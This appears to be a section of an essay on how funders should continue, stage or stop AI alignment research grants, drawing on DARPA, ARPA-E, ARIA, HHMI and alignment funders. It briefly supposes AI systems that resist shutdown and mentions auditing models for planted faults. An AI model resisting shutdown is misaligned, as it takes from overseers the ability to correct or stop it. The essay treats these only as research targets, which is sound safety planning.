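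## Deciding whether to continue, expand or stop funding

An agenda with a 25% chance of finishing before the deadline may be an excellent or a poor use of a funder's money. The 25% applies to the whole agenda, including work that other people have already paid for. The funder is deciding whether to make one more grant, and the value of that grant depends only on what it would change.

### What a grant adds

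A funder can write the value of a grant as

(chance of success with the grant − chance without it) × value of success + value of partial results + value of what the funder learns

Suppose a funder has $10 million for one of two agendas and measures value in percentage points of catastrophic risk removed. Agenda A has a 60% chance of finishing before the deadline and already has plenty of money, so the grant would raise its chance only to 61%. Agenda B has a 10% chance and is short of staff, and the grant would raise its chance to 13%.

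| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without and with the grant | 60%, 61% | 10%, 13% |
| Risk removed if the agenda succeeds | 2 points | 2 points |
| Value of the higher chance of success | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Value of partial results | 0.02 | 0 |
| Value of what the funder learns | 0 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.04 | 0.07 |

B should get the money, although it will probably fail.

Learning from a grant is valuable only if it could change a later decision. In this example, the grant has a 25% chance of showing that B can't work. If it did, the funder would move next year's $10 million from B to A, where it is worth 0.04 points. The expected gain from learning is therefore 25% of 0.04, or 0.01 points.

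B's lead depends on its chance rising from 10% to 13%. If the grant raised that chance by less than 1.5 percentage points, A would be the better choice, and nobody can estimate such changes that precisely. For an all-or-nothing problem, the log-uniform model described earlier gives a rough estimate of the gain. If the upper limit is 350 times the effort so far, adding 10% to that effort has about a 1.6% chance of producing the solution. Asking the team what the money would let it do that it can't do now also helps. A team with no good answer probably resembles agenda A, however promising its results are.

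Another funder might have paid for the same work. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest based partly on guesses, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give $1 billion in 2026, more than half of the total it lists. If Coefficient Giving would have funded an agenda anyway, a smaller donor's grant mostly saves Coefficient Giving money.

### Funding in stages

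A funder who is unsure whether B deserves $10 million can pay it in stages:

1. Write down the finish line and the date by which the result is needed.
2. Choose one progress measure, and fix the test so that later readings are comparable.
3. State what exponential growth, a ceiling and a stall would each predict for the next reading.
4. Set the date of that reading and decide what to do after each possible result.
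5. Pay for the work up to that date, including the cost of the test.
6. Compare the reading with the predictions, update the probabilities, and follow the plan or explain in writing why not.

The predictions have to come before the result because people can explain almost any result afterwards. A team whose measure showed no progress can say it spent the year laying foundations, which may be true. But if it expected to spend the year that way, it could have predicted the lack of progress and named another result that would show whether the foundations were sound.

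Suppose a team is building a tool that reads a model's internals to help an AI auditor find planted faults. The auditor finds 35% of the faults by chat alone. The goal is 85%, a gain of 50 points, on models the team has never seen. In three tests six months apart, the tool's gains over chat alone were 3, 6 and 12 points, with a typical error of 3 points.

| Explanation | Gain predicted for the next test | Plan |
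|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 24 | At 20 or more, expand the team |
| Growth towards a ceiling of 18 | about 16 | From 14 to 20, pay only for work on a new method |
| Stall | 12 | Below 14, stop, with three months' pay for the staff |

An agenda that is still doubling would score 20 or more about 91% of the time. One approaching the ceiling would do so 9% of the time, and a stalled one almost never. The test is worse at telling an agenda near the ceiling from a stalled one, because a stalled agenda would score above 14 a quarter of the time. Four times as many trials would halve the error and cut that chance to 9%.

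In the earlier example with a starting prior, two doublings raised the probability of continued doubling to about 55%, leaving 29% for the ceiling and 16% for the stall. If the funder starts from those probabilities, a gain of 22 points raises the probability of continued doubling to 92%, and a gain of 15 points lowers it to 2%.

Even a gain of 22 points would not make the tool useful yet, because the best tool in AuditBench, text completion with a helper model, brought a similar gain without access to the audited model's internals. The funder would be paying for the next doubling, so the plan should also set a deadline for the tool to beat that simpler method.

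### DeepMind's two-week limit

Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind use much shorter stages for exploratory projects. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that his team lets people follow their curiosity but aims to check after an "aggressive two weeks" whether they have found an objective task on which their idea proves true and useful. If they haven't, they try another approach to the same problem or move to a different one.

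The team allows extensions but advises granting only one, with its own time limit. It also recommends discussing the decision with someone outside the project. Some work, such as developing new model architectures, needs longer because each experiment takes more time.

The rule came partly from the team's slow work on sparse autoencoders, and nobody has compared it with an alternative. The closest thing to a counterexample is Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which Nanda's team considers unusually successful at exploration. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. Nanda's team thinks this looser approach suits Lindsey's group better than it would most researchers, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do.

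The two-week limit applies to each idea rather than to the whole agenda, so a team could drop ten ideas in five months and still have good reason to keep working on interpretability. A funder could fairly ask how many ideas the team tried and why it dropped them. The answers would be more informative than a report on the one idea that survived.

### Stage gates at DARPA and ARPA-E

A stage gate is a review that a project must pass to receive its next payment. The best-known stage gates in public research come from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and its energy counterpart, ARPA-E. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes how DARPA's practice has changed. In the 1960s and 1990s, the agency mostly funded people it considered good. Its directors George Heilmeier (1975–77) and Tony Tether (2001–08) emphasised "go/no-go" reviews,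 and under Tether, missing a milestone could end a project. The share of DARPA's money that went to university researchers fell by half during his tenure. Tether was also steering the agency towards military applications, so the reviews may not have caused the fall.

ARPA-E sets numerical targets at the start of a programme. In 2010 it launched a programme on storing electricity for the grid and required applicants to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Researchers report every quarter, and programme directors can change a project's milestones, budget and length. They expand projects more often than they cut them, but projects that miss major milestones are far more likely to end early.

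*Know when to fold ’em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used the agency's internal records to study these decisions. Programme staff reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. This suggests that staff could recognise weak projects, though the cuts could also have disrupted the work. The records can't show what the projects would have achieved with their full budgets.

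Stage gates may be most useful for letting a funder take more risk at the start, because a funder who can stop a bad project after a year loses less money by approving it. According to Azoulay and colleagues, about half of ARPA-E's projects from 2009 to 2015 would not have been funded if the agency had chosen proposals by reviewers' scores alone. Goldstein and Kearney found that programme directors tended to choose proposals on which experts disagreed, without a significant loss in short-term performance.

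It is less clear whether gates lead to more breakthroughs. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) concluded that active management was important to the agency but did not ensure success. One great success can make up for many failures, and a review after a few years is unlikely to identify it.

Azoulay and colleagues also think this model suits only some research. The technology should exist but be relatively unexplored, and the goal must have measurable steps. They doubt that the model suits the BRAIN Initiative, a US programme to understand the human brain, because there is no practical way to measure how well scientists understand the brain. The same objection applies to completely reverse-engineering a neural network. Finding planted faults or verifying a fixed piece of software fits the model much better.

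### How ARIA stopped

Britain's ARIA has stopped two rounds of its Safeguarded AI programme since late 2025, but neither time because a research team had missed a milestone. In the first case, ARIA reports that Dalrymple already doubted he would select anyone for the £18 million award, but had not realised he could abandon the selection so close to the deadline until the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping it immediately. The chief executive agreed.

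With a written plan, ARIA might have considered that question earlier. For example, it could have stated which abilities it wanted the new organisation to develop and agreed to reconsider the award if ordinary AI models acquired them first. Applicants might then have spent less time on proposals.

When ARIA dropped the second round, it let existing projects run to their scheduled end and considered extensions only for a few teams with exceptional progress, according to Ammann's programme page. This costs more than stopping at once, but researchers can rely on the money they were promised. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann lists questions to revisit before then, including whether alignment methods still work as AI improves and whether to open another funding round. A funder could turn such questions into a stage gate by setting a date for answering each one and stating which answer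 would change the plan.

### What alignment funders ask for

Alignment funders have published a good deal about how they choose projects. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists five criteria in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025). A proposal should be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and the team should be likely to deliver with the resources it requests. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on their milestones, and checks at the end whether they achieved the agreed outcomes. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks in *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* whether milestones are ambitious, well defined and achievable in the time stated.

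These criteria test whether a team can finish its project, which is easier than testing whether the project's agenda will finish before dangerous AI arrives. A team could meet every milestone for two years while the agenda fell further behind. To catch this, a funder would have to compare results across grants and check them against a deadline.

Grants are shorter than most agendas. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) offers funding for one to three years. Staged funding works only if somebody has money for the next stage, which is not guaranteed. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026) announced 60 Alignment Project grants and a second round to come, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* page describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

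The largest recent grant has different kinds of conditions. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. Resolution works on alignment theory and rigorous experiments, and hopes either to make progress or to find out why alignment is hard. Hiring conditions make sense for an organisation that has to grow quickly, since money it can't use is better spent elsewhere. But they don't test whether the research is working, so Resolution could meet them even if its research had stalled.

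Coefficient Giving uses forecasting in its own work and points out that explicit probabilities make accuracy measurable. A funder that recorded a probability for each milestone could check after a few dozen grants whether its 60% forecasts came true about 60% of the time. Alignment forecasters have very few such records, and funders are well placed to build them.

### Short trials or long commitments

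Some people favour short trials because they worry about money and talent going to dead ends, while others prefer long commitments for fear of stopping the rare project whose success would have justified funding all the others.

The best-known evidence for long commitments comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists who joined the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) between 1993 and 1995 with similarly accomplished scientists on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI tolerates early failure and lets its investigators choose their own direction. The NIH grants had short review cycles, deliverables set in advance and little forgiveness for failure at renewal. The study compared how each group's output changed up to 2006, giving more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled the HHMI group. HHMI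 investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and were more likely to explore new subjects.

HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, so it may have spotted promise that the researchers could not measure. It also gave them unusual freedom along with long funding, so the study can't show how much the length alone contributed. Nintil's *HHMI and NIH* calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that a model built for a narrow elite would work for everyone. Pierre Azoulay also thinks it's unclear how well the model would scale.

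The study also ran for more than a decade and counted citations. An alignment funder with a deadline in five years needs a particular result by then, and a brilliant paper on another subject would not help. Still, the finding is a good reason not to judge exploratory researchers on deliverables they had to name before they started.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* gives an example of a rare, large return in alignment. In 2023, Manifund's regranters, who award grants from budgets it gives them, gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million and calculates a 53-fold return. That would make the grant worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had given away through regranting.

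Manifund wrote this while raising money, and the 20% is a guess. If Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit, the grant no longer pays for the whole scheme. The calculation also measures success by money raised later, which shows that another funder was impressed but not that alignment is any closer to being solved.

The decision depends mainly on how often projects that would eventually succeed look promising early. Suppose projects take three years, 5% of them would succeed if fully funded, and a funder can afford 60 project-years. It could fund 20 projects to the end and expect one success. Or it could fund each project for one year and continue only those that look promising, which would mistakenly include 10% of the projects that would fail.

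| Future successes that look promising after a year | Projects started | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 48 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 47 | 1.9 |
| No trial, all funded for three years | 20 | 1.0 |

Short trials do better if more than about 41% of the agendas that would eventually succeed show promise in their first year. That seems plausible for a tool with a good proxy task, but not for a theory with nothing to measure until the proof is finished.

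The answer also depends on having enough good projects. If only 20 exist, trials with a 50% detection rate find an average of 0.5 successes and leave more than half of the money unspent. EA Funds, which launched a fund for early-stage AI projects in 2026, believes that the field is short of organisations and will soon have far more money. If so, stopping a sound project early now does more harm than funding a doubtful one for another year. EA Funds expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest.

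Repeated reviews increase the risk of stopping good work. In the example with planted faults, an agenda that is still doubling has a 9% chance of missing the 20-point mark at each review. After four equally reliable reviews, nearly a third of such agendas would have missed it at least once. Repeating a failed test before acting on the result would reduce this risk. If the errors are independent, a doubling agenda would fail twice in a row less than 1% of the time.

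A funder could also fund people separately from methods. Researchers would have secure salaries for several years, while each method would have to pass its own tests. That would protect the freedom that seems to have helped at HHMI without continuing to fund a stalled method, though it would still be expensive if the funder chose the wrong people.

### Agendas that may fail together

The value of a grant also depends on what else the field is funding. Suppose agenda A has a 60% chance of success, and the funder can add one more:

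- Agenda C has a 40% chance but relies on the same assumptions as A, so it works only if A does. Adding it leaves the chance that at least one succeeds at 60%.
- Agenda D has a 10% chance that is independent of A's. Adding it raises the chance to 64%.

If one success is enough, D is worth more than C, even though it is only a quarter as likely to succeed. An agenda that worked only where A failed would be even better, raising the total chance of success to 70%.

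In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai would often put a less reliable alignment method ahead of a more reliable one if it fails for different reasons than other methods do. They imagine ten methods that each fail 10% of the time, any one of which would be enough for safety. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always coincide, the chance is still 10%. Dung and Mai compared seven methods, some in use and others only proposed, with seven possible causes of failure and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of these causes. For example, AI capabilities may jump suddenly, or developers may reject safety measures that make their systems less useful.

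They also recommend keeping some methods in reserve. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for instance, another way of training them would help. A reserve method has to be ready by then, so a funder might keep a small team on it even when it is unlikely to be needed.

Several research agendas can also be late for a shared reason. If they all rely on AI assistants to do most of the work, they will all be delayed if the assistants are less capable than expected. If the deadline comes early, every agenda that needs ten years will miss it. A portfolio should therefore include some work that would be useful within a year or two. Having more than one funder also helps, because agendas that depend on the same funder can all lose their money after a single misjudgement.

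### The incentive to report rising measures

When funding depends on a measure of progress, researchers have a reason to choose one that will rise. They can do this without dishonesty, by proposing milestones they already expect to meet. Paying them for each milestone strengthens the temptation, because if they miss an ambitious target they may not be able to cover next month's salaries.

Changing milestones creates a similar problem. ARPA-E's directors have good reason to do this, because research rarely goes as planned. But if a team expected a gain of 24 points, reached 14 and then agreed a new target of 15, its record would soon show a success. The funder should keep the original prediction on record next to the new target.

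Funders can reduce these incentives by paying an outside group to run the test on models the team has never seen. They can also ask the team to report every measure it tracked. A small grant may not justify the expense of an outside test, but the test costs little compared with several more years of funding for a stalled agenda.

The hardest result for researchers to report is that their own agenda isn't working, because they may lose their jobs. MIRI's leaders reported this about their own private research in 2020. A funder could make such reports more likely by promising that if a team recommends stopping its agenda, its members will get a year's salary while they start something else. Some teams might give up too early in order to get the money. But if an agenda costs several million dollars a year, one honest report could save more than the promised salaries cost.
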